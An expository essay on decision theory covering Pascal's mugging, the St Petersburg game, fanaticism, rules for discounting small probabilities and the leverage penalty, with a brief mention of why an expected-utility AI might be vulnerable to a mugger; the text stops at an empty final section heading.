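# Ignoring small probabilities and penalising claims of large influence: rules against choices driven by enormous stakes

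## How large stakes can outweigh small probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total. This is sensible for most choices. But a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small, so an agent that follows the advice literally may give up something certain and valuable for a gamble it will almost surely lose. The problem is three centuries old, and people still disagree about whether the theory is wrong, the agent is using the wrong probabilities, or there is no mistake.

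### Expected utility

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Utility is a number for how good, or how preferable, an outcome is. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected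 utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, so a single enormous utility can determine the result.

Many authors use expected value instead, which averages value itself, such as the number of lives saved. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) distinguishes expected value from expected utility, because utility may rise more slowly than value and may even level off. The agents who face problems in the cases below have utilities that do not level off, and for them two thousand happy days are exactly twice as good as one thousand.

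Why should anyone maximise expected utility? One argument appeals to results over the long run. A more formal one starts from four conditions on preferences, which Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, states as follows (here in words):

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
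- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and some third prospect is better than a gamble between Y and that same prospect at the same odds.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility on some scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Defenders of the conditions add that an agent that breaks one of them could accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss.

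The standard versions of the theorem also imply that utility is bounded, meaning that the scale has a ceiling and a floor that no outcome passes. This conflicts with the view that more happy lives are always proportionally better. The bound comes mainly from continuity. If utility had no ceiling, one could construct a gamble with infinite expected utility. Continuity requires that some mixture of this gamble with a sure $1 be worse than a sure $2, but any chance of the gamble, however slim, makes the mixture better than the $2. (The conflict needs gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If gambles have only finitely many, an agent can satisfy all four axioms on an unbounded scale.) An agent with unbounded utilities therefore cannot use the full set of axioms to justify its choices. Bounding utility does not automatically stop large stakes from outweighing small probabilities either,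 since, as Kosonen notes, a very high ceiling still leaves room for enormous payoffs.

### The St Petersburg game

The oldest case of the problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected value. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a version of it in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. The gamble is named after the city where the Imperial Academy's journal published a discussion of it by Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.

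Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, and the probability of its taking exactly n flips is 1 in 2ⁿ. The expected winnings are therefore

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

and this sum passes every finite amount. A person who maximises expected money should pay any finite fee for a single play. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the chance of winning no more than $4 is three in four. Even a fee of $30 looks odd on inspection. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expectation, so the total reaches $30 only if the player counts the prize for thirty flips, which is a little over a billion dollars at odds of a little over a billion to one.

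Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both replied that money matters less the more of it one has. Cramer calculated that if the value of money grows only as its square root, the game is worth a little under three coins (in his version the prizes began at one coin). This doesn't solve the underlying problem, because, as the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934, one can raise the prizes fast enough to offset any such decline, as long as utility has no upper limit. The modern version pays 2ⁿ units of utility, which might be days of happy life.

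The objection that no bank could pay doesn't help much either. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed that if the player gives any probability above zero to the bank being able to pay, the expected utility of the offer is still infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinity.

### Pascal's Mugging

A second case involves only finite stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows give 3↑↑3, which is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one beneath it, about 7.6 trillion levels high. Four arrows give a number so large that the three-arrow number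 is negligible in comparison.

The threat is absurd, and a sensible agent gives it a tiny probability, but that probability does not shrink as fast as the number of victims grows. Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that applies a complexity penalty, halving a hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before any evidence) for each extra bit needed to describe it. The story about magic powers takes many bits to describe, but the number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very few. If the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

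The far-fetched possibilities cancel out only if refusing to pay is exactly as likely to save just as many people by some equally strange route. Any difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the stakes, outweighs everything else the agent cares about. A person would laugh the stranger off. Yudkowsky was thinking about how to design an AI, and he worried that a program that computed expected utilities this way would have no similar instinct to dismiss the stranger, whose claim could then override the program's concern for the whole Earth. He offered no solution that satisfied him.

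In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer and used numbers small enough to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day by magic, with extra days of happy life. Pascal's utility rises by the same amount with each extra happy day, without bound, and the 10 livres in the wallet are worth one such day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He would break even if promised 10 quadrillion days, but the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 days and the wallet is worth only one.

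A more sceptical Pascal would have done no better. If p is his probability that the mugger will deliver on any promise and c is the value of the wallet, then any promise larger than c/p has positive expected value. The mugger only has to hear p before he names his figure:

| Pascal's probability that the mugger delivers | Promise that breaks even (happy days) | Promise with an expected surplus of 99 days |
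|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10³² |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰² |

The table holds p fixed along each row while the promise grows, which is a questionable assumption. Pascal resists it early in Bostrom's dialogue. He allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, but thinks it much less likely that he would bring 20,000. Pascal gives up this defence when he agrees to name one probability for every promise, "however extravagantly generous".

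In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue from this point. Their Pascal refuses to give a single figure and lets his probability fall as the promise rises. The outcome depends on how fast it falls. If it falls only with the square root of the number of days, the mugger can still win by promising enough days, because a promise a million times larger is only a thousand times less likely. Pascal picks a steeper rule: the chance of receiving x days is 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000). Under this rule, every promise has an expected worth of less than a millionth of a day.

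The mugger answers that for an offer of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same offer, so the expected total again grows without limit. Pascal can choose a still steeper rule, under which the probability falls even faster as the offer grows, and formally it works. But when the mugger asks what reason he has for it, other than wanting to keep his wallet, Pascal has none. He can easily find a rule that lets him refuse, but it is hard to justify such steep scepticism without assuming that he should refuse.

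Hiller and Hasan also explain why the mugging is a different problem from the St Petersburg game. The chances in the game come from a coin, and an agent who knows the coin is fair should not revise them. In the mugging, the chances are the agent's own opinion of a stranger, which may well be wrong. However, while the game has to be offered, the mugging problem can arise at any moment, because anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly able to give them an immeasurably large reward.

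### Fanaticism and the long run

Philosophers call the general view behind these verdicts fanaticism, or sometimes recklessness. It holds that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite gain such that it is better to have that probability of the larger gain, and otherwise nothing, than to have the sure gain. Fanaticism is compatible with turning down a long shot whose prize is too small. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also states the negative counterpart, which holds that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, however small, there is some greater loss such that it is better to suffer the first loss for sure than to face that probability of the greater one.

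In mild cases, letting large stakes outweigh small probabilities is ordinary prudence. In Russell's example, a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. She is probably right to stay away, even though going would probably do no harm. Fanaticism applies the same reasoning to any probability above zero, however small. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making possible an endless succession of blissful lives. A donor who maximises expected value would fund the physics, even if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

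Real arguments also use large stakes to outweigh small probabilities. Russell cites one that Bostrom made in 2003 about the number of people who could live if humanity settled other galaxies. On its most conservative estimate, lowering by one part in 10²⁴ the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects does more good than saving a hundred thousand lives directly.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and argues for it without assuming expected value theory. Russell finds two of the main arguments unpersuasive as they stand and says he does not know whether the view is true. A more familiar defence of the gambles is that they give good results in the long run. If someone repeats the same gamble many times and the trials are independent, the laws of large numbers make the average result per trial overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Maximising expected value is therefore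 overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy over enough trials.

Repeating a gamble with a tiny chance of success may not make a win likely within a lifetime. Suppose that Pascal meets a new mugger every day for eighty years, each with an independent 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being genuine. He would hand over about 29,000 wallets, and his chance of ever receiving a reward would be about 3 in a trillion. He would need something like 10¹⁶ muggings before a reward became likely, and the mugger can always name a prize with even longer odds.

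Kosonen illustrates the point with a story she calls "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to flip a biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and each tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of torment. There is time for 20 million flips, and the chance that any of them lands heads is 1 in a googolplex. Pascal maximises expected utility, so he accepts every time, and the almost certain result is a billion years of torment and no happy planets.

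The long-run argument is appealing because it rests on the idea that one should adopt whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best. In this story, that policy is to refuse. So the principle behind the argument, applied consistently, sometimes counts against maximising expected utility, and it does so in just the cases where the argument was meant to support maximising. Kosonen allows that maximising may still be the best policy for people in their actual circumstances, but she objects that this cannot show it to be rational always and for everyone.

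Three proposed rules would let Pascal refuse the mugger. Under probability discounting, the agent keeps its beliefs but treats any probability below some threshold as zero when choosing. The other two rules change the agent's beliefs. The leverage penalty, which grew out of a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson, lowers the prior probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. Stakes-sensitive scepticism, which the philosopher Peter Baumann urged in reply to Bostrom's mugger, gives a claim less credence the larger the promised payoff.

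## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

Probability discounting is the oldest of the three rules. The agent ignores probabilities below its threshold and maximises expected utility with the rest, so it can think the mugger might be telling the truth and still keep the wallet. Some authors call the rule Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it a few months after he invented the St Petersburg game.

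### Bernoulli's proposal

In February 1714 Nicolas Bernoulli told the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort that anyone who paid an infinite sum to play the St. Petersburg game would certainly lose, because it is "morally impossible" for the game to go on forever (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). He concluded that the fair price of a gamble is not always its average payoff, and that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they would pay. He likewise thought that a ticket in a lottery with one or two very large prizes is worth less than its proportional share of the prize money.

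The phrase "morally impossible" came from Nicolaus's uncle Jakob, as Neugebauer (2010) explains in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. Jakob Bernoulli called something morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is no greater than that difference. Courts can rarely be completely certain, so he wanted magistrates to fix a probability that would be high enough, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000. Judges would then have a reference point and could not favour one side. Nicolaus, who had written his thesis on the use of probability in law, applied the idea to games of chance.

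In 1728 Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolaus Bernoulli that people won't pay much to play the St Petersburg game because enormous sums bring little extra pleasure. Bernoulli disagreed. He replied that sensible people refuse to pay 20 coins to play because they are almost sure to lose money, and that they would refuse however much they might enjoy a hundred million coins.

He then tried to work out a threshold from that refusal. In the version he and Cramer discussed, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expectation. The smallest prize above 20 coins is 32, and the chance of winning 32 or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. Someone who treats such a win as impossible therefore treats a probability of 1/32 as zero. The 16-coin prize also has a probability of 1/32, so it must be ignored too, and the four remaining prizes make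 the game worth 2 coins. When he repeated the calculation for his cousin Daniel in 1732, he kept the 16-coin prize, since 16 is less than 20, and got 2½.

Bernoulli did not claim much precision for either figure. He had already told Cramer that it is impossible to determine exactly where a probability becomes negligible, and that there is hardly more reason to treat a probability of 1/100 as zero than one of 1/99.

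### The proposed thresholds

Later writers looked for a threshold in the risks that people already disregard. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), who translated his 1777 essay as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, explain that his mortality tables gave a man of 56 roughly this chance of dying on a given day. Men of that age do not worry about this risk. Buffon thought the fear of death much stronger than any feeling about money, so he set a higher threshold of 1 in 1,000 for money.

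The Marquis de Condorcet arrived at a threshold of 1 in 144,768. Kosonen reports that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old man's, and that Condorcet thought nobody would worry about this difference. But Neugebauer lists him among those who objected to treating small probabilities as equal to zero.

The historian Edward Gibbon thought that this kind of evidence proved little. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796) he agreed that people ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying today, but said their calm was the effect of "thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether we would be perfectly at ease if a public lottery were about to choose someone for immediate death and one of its ten thousand tickets had our name on it. The probability is the same as in Buffon's case, and the lottery differs only in forcing us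 to think about it.

Others gave thresholds with less argument. Neugebauer records that Jean le Rond d'Alembert would not stake a fair amount of money on chances of 1 in 128 or less, and that Daniel Bernoulli told Buffon he would prefer a threshold of 1 in 100,000. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel called events with a probability below 1 in a million impossible "on the human scale", below 1 in 10¹⁵ impossible on the terrestrial scale, and below 1 in 10⁵⁰ impossible on the cosmic scale. Borel was claiming that such events will not happen, which is a stronger claim than that people should ignore them.

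The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the rule in 2019, suggested a far lower threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵). As Kosonen describes his view, the threshold is subjective within reason, so people can reasonably use different ones.

Each of these thresholds gives the St Petersburg game a finite price. In the version that pays 2ⁿ dollars after n flips, each possible length adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the price in dollars equals the number of flips in the longest game the agent still counts. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 makes the game worth $13, because a game of 13 flips has a probability of 1 in 8,192 and a game of 14 flips has a probability of 1 in 16,384. A threshold of 1 in 2⁵⁰ makes it worth $50.

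| Whose threshold | Probabilities ignored | Longest game that counts | Price of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli (1732) | 1 in 64 or less | 5 flips | $5 |
| d'Alembert | 1 in 128 or less | 6 flips | $6 |
| Buffon (general) | below 1 in 10,000 | 13 flips | $13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | below 1 in 100,000 | 16 flips | $16 |
| Condorcet | below 1 in 144,768 | 17 flips | $17 |
| Borel (human scale) | below 1 in 1 million | 19 flips | $19 |
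| Monton | below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 flips | $50 |

The prices are surprisingly close. Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, yet it raises the price by only $37, because halving the threshold adds just one flip. The choice of threshold matters more than this suggests. If the prizes were 4ⁿ dollars instead, the price would be about $16,000 under Buffon's threshold and about $2 quadrillion under Monton's. Both prices would still be finite, because only finitely many prizes count, however fast they grow. The rule therefore also works for the faster-growing games that Karl Menger used to refute Cramer's and Daniel Bernoulli's solutions.

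### Why ignore them at all

One argument for ignoring very small probabilities is that people already seem to do so. Neugebauer asked people how much they would pay for versions of the St Petersburg game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. Beyond about six tosses, they offered no more for a longer game, even though its top prize was higher. He concludes that they were neglecting outcomes with probabilities of about 1 in 64 or less. This is decent evidence of how people treat small-stakes gambles, but it gives little support to a general rule, since nobody should ignore a 1-in-64 chance of being killed.

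Where their lives are at stake, people act on much smaller probabilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending Monton's approach, discusses an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and wearing a seatbelt for the journey does not seem at all fanatical. An agent with Buffon's threshold could ignore the danger of that drive, and of one ten times as long. With Monton's threshold, it could ignore only the danger of a drive of less than half a millimetre. The low threshold leaves ordinary caution alone, but it also means that the rule gets little support from what people ordinarily disregard. (A driver who looks at each short trip separately might still talk himself out of the belt, which is a problem about repeated choices.)

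The main motive today for ignoring very small probabilities is to avoid fanaticism. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of keeping his word. That is a fifth of Monton's threshold, so a Pascal who followed Monton would keep his wallet. Raising the offer would not help the mugger, because the threshold does not depend on the size of the prize. Pascal can therefore admit that his probability stays the same as the promise grows, and he does not need the ever-steeper scepticism that he struggled to justify in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue.

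Donors face the same issue. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes rounding very low probabilities down to zero as a common way to moderate fanaticism. The organisation includes a decision theory of this kind in a tool for planning donations. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers a case in which 10²⁴ people could live in the future and $4,000 spent on bednets saves one life today. By expected value, spending the $4,000 on anything that lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 1 in 10²⁴ is better than buying bednets. On the essay's view, a donor should ignore a project that lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰ and buy the bednets. The donor should not ignore the option of spending a billion dollars on AI safety, which Greaves and MacAskill estimate would lower the risk by about 1 in 100,000. The rule therefore excludes some arguments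 based on the enormous value of the future but not others, depending on the probabilities involved.

A more technical motive comes from games that have no expected value at all, finite or infinite. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, someone again flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes an odd number of flips n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n dollars. If n is even, the player pays 2ⁿ/n dollars. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

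1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The sum approaches about 0.69 when the terms are added in this order, but the game does not require this order. Taking two gains for every loss (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …) gives a sum of about 1.04, and other orders can give any total. So expected utility theory does not determine whether the game is worth a dollar.

In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Nicholas Smith (2014) proposes that the agent ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Only finitely many terms then remain, and a finite sum is the same in any order. Buffon's threshold leaves thirteen terms and a price of 73 cents, while a threshold of 1 in 2⁵⁰ leaves fifty terms and a price of 68 cents. Smith argues that a rational agent may do this because no practical task demands infinite precision, so a decision-maker must be allowed some tolerance,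 just as a carpenter is.

The title of Smith's paper refers to the idea that the values and probabilities of a gamble's outcomes should determine what the gamble is worth. Agents with different thresholds do not fit this idea, because two of them can agree on every payoff and probability in the Pasadena game and still disagree by five cents about its price.

Smith holds only that ignoring small probabilities is permitted, whereas Monton holds that it is required. Permission seems to be enough for the Pasadena game, since the aim is to let a rational agent put some price on it. The difference matters more for the mugging, because if Smith is right, Pascal may keep his wallet but would also make no mistake by handing it over. Anyone who thinks that paying is irrational needs Monton's stronger claim. An argument from tolerance does not establish that claim, since it shows only that an agent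 may ignore small probabilities, just as a carpenter may ignore a hair's breadth.

### Is any threshold arbitrary?

In his reply to Bernoulli, Cramer objected that he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero, though he could find out how much wealth he would care about by consulting himself.

The modern version of the objection, which Kosonen takes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is more damaging: no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and only those. Suppose someone with unbounded utilities uses Monton's threshold. They will give everything they own to a mugger with a 1-in-1.9-quadrillion chance of being honest, if the promised reward is large enough, but nothing to a mugger with a 1-in-2.1-quadrillion chance, however large the reward. Refusing the second mugger looks sensible, but paying the first is as fanatical as the choices the rule was supposed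 to prevent, and the two muggers are almost equally credible.

Ignoring small probabilities also has a drawback. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that an agent who excludes improbable states becomes indifferent between two risks below the threshold, even if one is much less likely or has a much worse outcome. Such an agent would see no reason to make a negligible risk a thousand times smaller, even for free.

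One reply is that the threshold is vague. Some probabilities are clearly negligible even though no precise number marks where they begin, just as some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of lost hairs makes a man bald. Kosonen thinks this mitigates the problem somewhat. It removes the absurdity of treating two nearly identical muggers in opposite ways. But a probability of 1 in a trillion is clearly above any threshold near Monton's, and at those odds the agent will still give up any finite good for a big enough prize.

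*Some thoughts on fanaticism* favours another of Monton's suggestions, which is to let the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero as it nears the threshold. Suppose, for instance, that the agent subtracts the threshold from every probability above it. A chance at twice the threshold then counts for half as much as it otherwise would, so a mugger with those odds has to promise twice as much. With a chance 1 per cent above the threshold, he has to promise about a hundred times as much. He can easily do so, which means that smoothing requires larger promises near the threshold but doesn't stop the muggings as long as utility has no ceiling.

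I think objectors can fairly say that how fanatical a choice seems depends on more than its probability. Wearing a seatbelt against a one-in-a-million danger is sensible because it takes almost no effort. Letting a million people die for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast reward seems fanatical, though the probability is the same. A threshold low enough to allow for wearing the seatbelt will also allow the terrible gamble.

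The remaining reply is that the threshold is personal. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments*, an old actuarial handbook, compares Buffon's fraction with Condorcet's and calls the choice obviously arbitrary, but allows that it may be useful for each man to determine the risk that "his own temperament enables him to disregard". Monton's position is similar. People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a given reward, and few would say that one attitude must be correct for everyone. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody can derive the right number, but it does not help with fanatical choices involving probabilities just above a person's chosen threshold.

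### Relying on what one knows

Some philosophers would decide which possibilities to ignore without using a numerical threshold. In one such proposal, which Kosonen calls knowledge-based discounting, the agent ignores possibilities it knows to be false and maximises expected utility over the rest. According to this argument, Pascal knows that the mugger will not bring him a thousand quadrillion happy days, so he should leave that possibility out of his calculation. The title of an unpublished paper by Tomi Francis and Kosonen, *Ignore outlandish possibilities*, expresses the same idea.

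Ignoring possibilities that the agent knows will not happen fits the mugging better than a numerical threshold does, since the problem with the mugger's story seems to be that it is outlandish. It fits games of chance less well, because it is disputed whether a player can know that a fair coin will not land tails fifty times running. Many philosophers say that the holder of a lottery ticket does not know that it will lose, however long the odds. If they are right, the player does not know how the coin will land either, and the St Petersburg game keeps its infinite value. If they are wrong, a high enough probability can amount to knowledge, and the rule again needs a threshold, though Kosonen allows that it may be vague and may vary with context. She also shows that new evidence can destroy such knowledge partway through a series of choices, which leaves the agent open to a money pump.

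Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) defends a related view in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. He sorts risks by how abnormal they would be, given the evidence, instead of by how probable they are. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for special explanation. A stranger turning out to have magical powers would call for one, but a particular ticket winning the lottery would not, because some ticket has to win. The buyer of a lottery ticket should therefore take the tiny chance of winning into account, while Pascal may ignore the mugger, even if the mugger's story is no less probable than a lottery win. However, the view still counts very improbable outcomes when they come from an ordinary chance process, so it helps less with enormous prizes that depend on coins or dice.

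### Choices that affect other people

A personal threshold is easiest to accept when the person who sets it also bears the risk. Kosonen describes a case in which someone puts others at risk by firing a gun into the air above a crowd in celebration. The shot gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person, but it will probably hit someone.

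Suppose the crowd numbers 20,000 and each person has a 1-in-25,000 chance of being hit. Each risk is below Buffon's threshold, so anyone who applies it will count only the excitement and should welcome the shot. Yet the chance that the bullet hits somebody is 20,000/25,000, or 80 per cent. Gibbon's lottery has the same structure, since someone is certain to die even though each of the ten thousand ticket holders faces a risk that is nearly negligible by Buffon's standard.

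If the shooter's own threshold is used, people who would never have accepted the risk have to bear it. Using each bystander's own threshold respects their attitudes to risk, but it can still approve a shot that will almost certainly injure one of them. Personal thresholds therefore seem unsuitable for choices like this one. The shooter should at least consider the chance that anyone is hit, and should not assume that his own tolerance for risk entitles him to impose it on others.

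Regulators have a version of this rule called the de minimis principle, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It allows an authority to ignore a sufficiently small risk, or at least treat it very differently from larger ones. A common benchmark is a one-in-a-million chance of death over a lifetime. The motive is partly practical, since an agency that investigated every conceivable hazard would have no time for the serious ones. But the size of the population also matters. If 300 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 300 of them can be expected to die from it.

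Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2020 that a threshold for ignoring small probabilities has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. If people apply the threshold to each risk separately, they can end up having to ignore things they should not, even the certain death of a person, because that death can be divided into many possible cases that are each improbable. Pruss (2022) gives a harmless example of the same problem in *How to discount small probabilities*. A game has so many equally likely prizes that the probability of winning any particular one falls below the threshold, although the game is clearly worth playing. The natural remedy is to combine the cases before applying the threshold, but Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ordinary people lack the information and time to work out all the combined risks, so a principle that requires this is of no use to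 them.

The second half of this argument seems weaker against a public agency than against a private person. An agency can estimate the total number of deaths from a pollutant, even if it cannot foresee everything. It can also publish its threshold in advance and apply it to everybody, as Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to do. The threshold will still be somewhat arbitrary, and the people exposed to the risk have a better claim to a say in setting it than an official whose temperament makes the risk tolerable to him.

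## The leverage penalty and the reasoning behind it

The leverage penalty changes the agent's prior probabilities and leaves its decision rule the same. A claim that the agent can affect a thousand times as many people starts out a thousand times less probable. The penalty responds to the general problem, illustrated by Pascal's mugger, that the utility at stake in a claim can grow faster than the claim's probability shrinks.

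### Why a penalty on complexity is not enough

The complexity penalty Yudkowsky had in mind in 2007 is based on work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and counts the bits in the shortest version of that program. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times less probable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that ordinary evidence easily makes up for this penalty. For example, anyone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had odds of about a million to one against it.

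The complexity penalty can deal with a mugger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of his home universe, its laws of physics and his reasons for making the offer would plausibly take more than 332 bits. Since 2³³² is about 10¹⁰⁰, the expected number of lives saved is then less than one. If he instead offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives, the description would have to be more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits long for the same defence to work, but the larger number adds only a few symbols to it.

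This holds whichever programming language is used. A language with no convenient way to write powers would need longer programs for such numbers, but the lengths in any two languages can differ only up to a fixed limit, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. Because that limit is the same for every number, changing the language cannot offset how quickly these numbers grow.

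The fact that probabilities must add up to 1 doesn't guarantee that they shrink fast enough without a leverage penalty. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* argued that the probability of there being N people must eventually fall faster than 1/N. This is true of typical numbers, but another reader replied that 3↑↑↑3 is not typical, because its very short description gives it far more probability than almost all other numbers of its size.

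Yudkowsky concludes that a promise must involve at least two successive exponentiations for its size to outweigh the complexity penalty. He would readily put the probability that a stranger controls the universe below 1 in 10¹⁸, so the figures in Bostrom's version do not trouble him. Claims about the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms within range of our telescopes do not trouble him either.

### Expected utilities that do not converge

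An agent that considers every hypothesis can get into difficulty even without a mugger. Suppose its first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and puts 4 lives at stake, the second has a probability of 1/4 and puts 16 at stake, and the third has a probability of 1/8 and puts 256 at stake, with the probability halving and the number of lives squaring each time. The expected numbers of lives are 2, 4, 32 and then 4,096, so the total grows without limit and the least probable hypotheses contribute most of it. Ordinary predictions do not have this problem, because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1.

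De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result of this kind. His agent feeds a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back and assigns it a utility. He assumes that:

- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits its observations so far;
- some computable function sets a positive lower limit on those probabilities, though the probabilities themselves need not be computable;
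- the utilities are unbounded, and at least as large in absolute value as some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every input the agent has not yet tried is undefined.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much a program of a given size can output before it stops. With all programs listed in order, B(n) is the largest output that any of the first n gives for the input in question. No computable function F can exceed B everywhere. If one did, a program could compute its own position p in the list and output F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as that output, so F does not exceed B at p. A small extension of this argument shows that B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.

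For each n, de Blanc then constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and gives the next outcome a utility with absolute value at least B(n). Because of the lower limit on probabilities, the odds against this hypothesis grow no faster than some computable function. B(n) therefore exceeds those odds for infinitely many n, and each time the hypothesis adds at least 1 to the expected utility sum or subtracts at least 1 from it. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. So in this setting, an agent with a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if that function is bounded.

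De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its utilities have no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined, and if they have no lower limit either, it is always undefined. Learning doesn't help, since infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite history. The proof assumes that the agent's utility depends only on its perceptions, which de Blanc admits is questionable. For people, this would mean caring about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. He does not claim that the result holds for other kinds of utility function. He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function, considering fewer hypotheses or, most simply, bounding the utilities.

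Undefined expected utilities are a worse problem than losing five dollars, because they give the agent no answer about what to do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* observed that paying the mugger is at least an answer, even if few people like it.

One could make the sums converge by penalising hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so the penalty would grow at least as fast as the number of lives. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky considers this but asks whether explanations that require more computation are less likely. An agent that accepted the penalty might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation to simulate.

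### Hanson's counting argument

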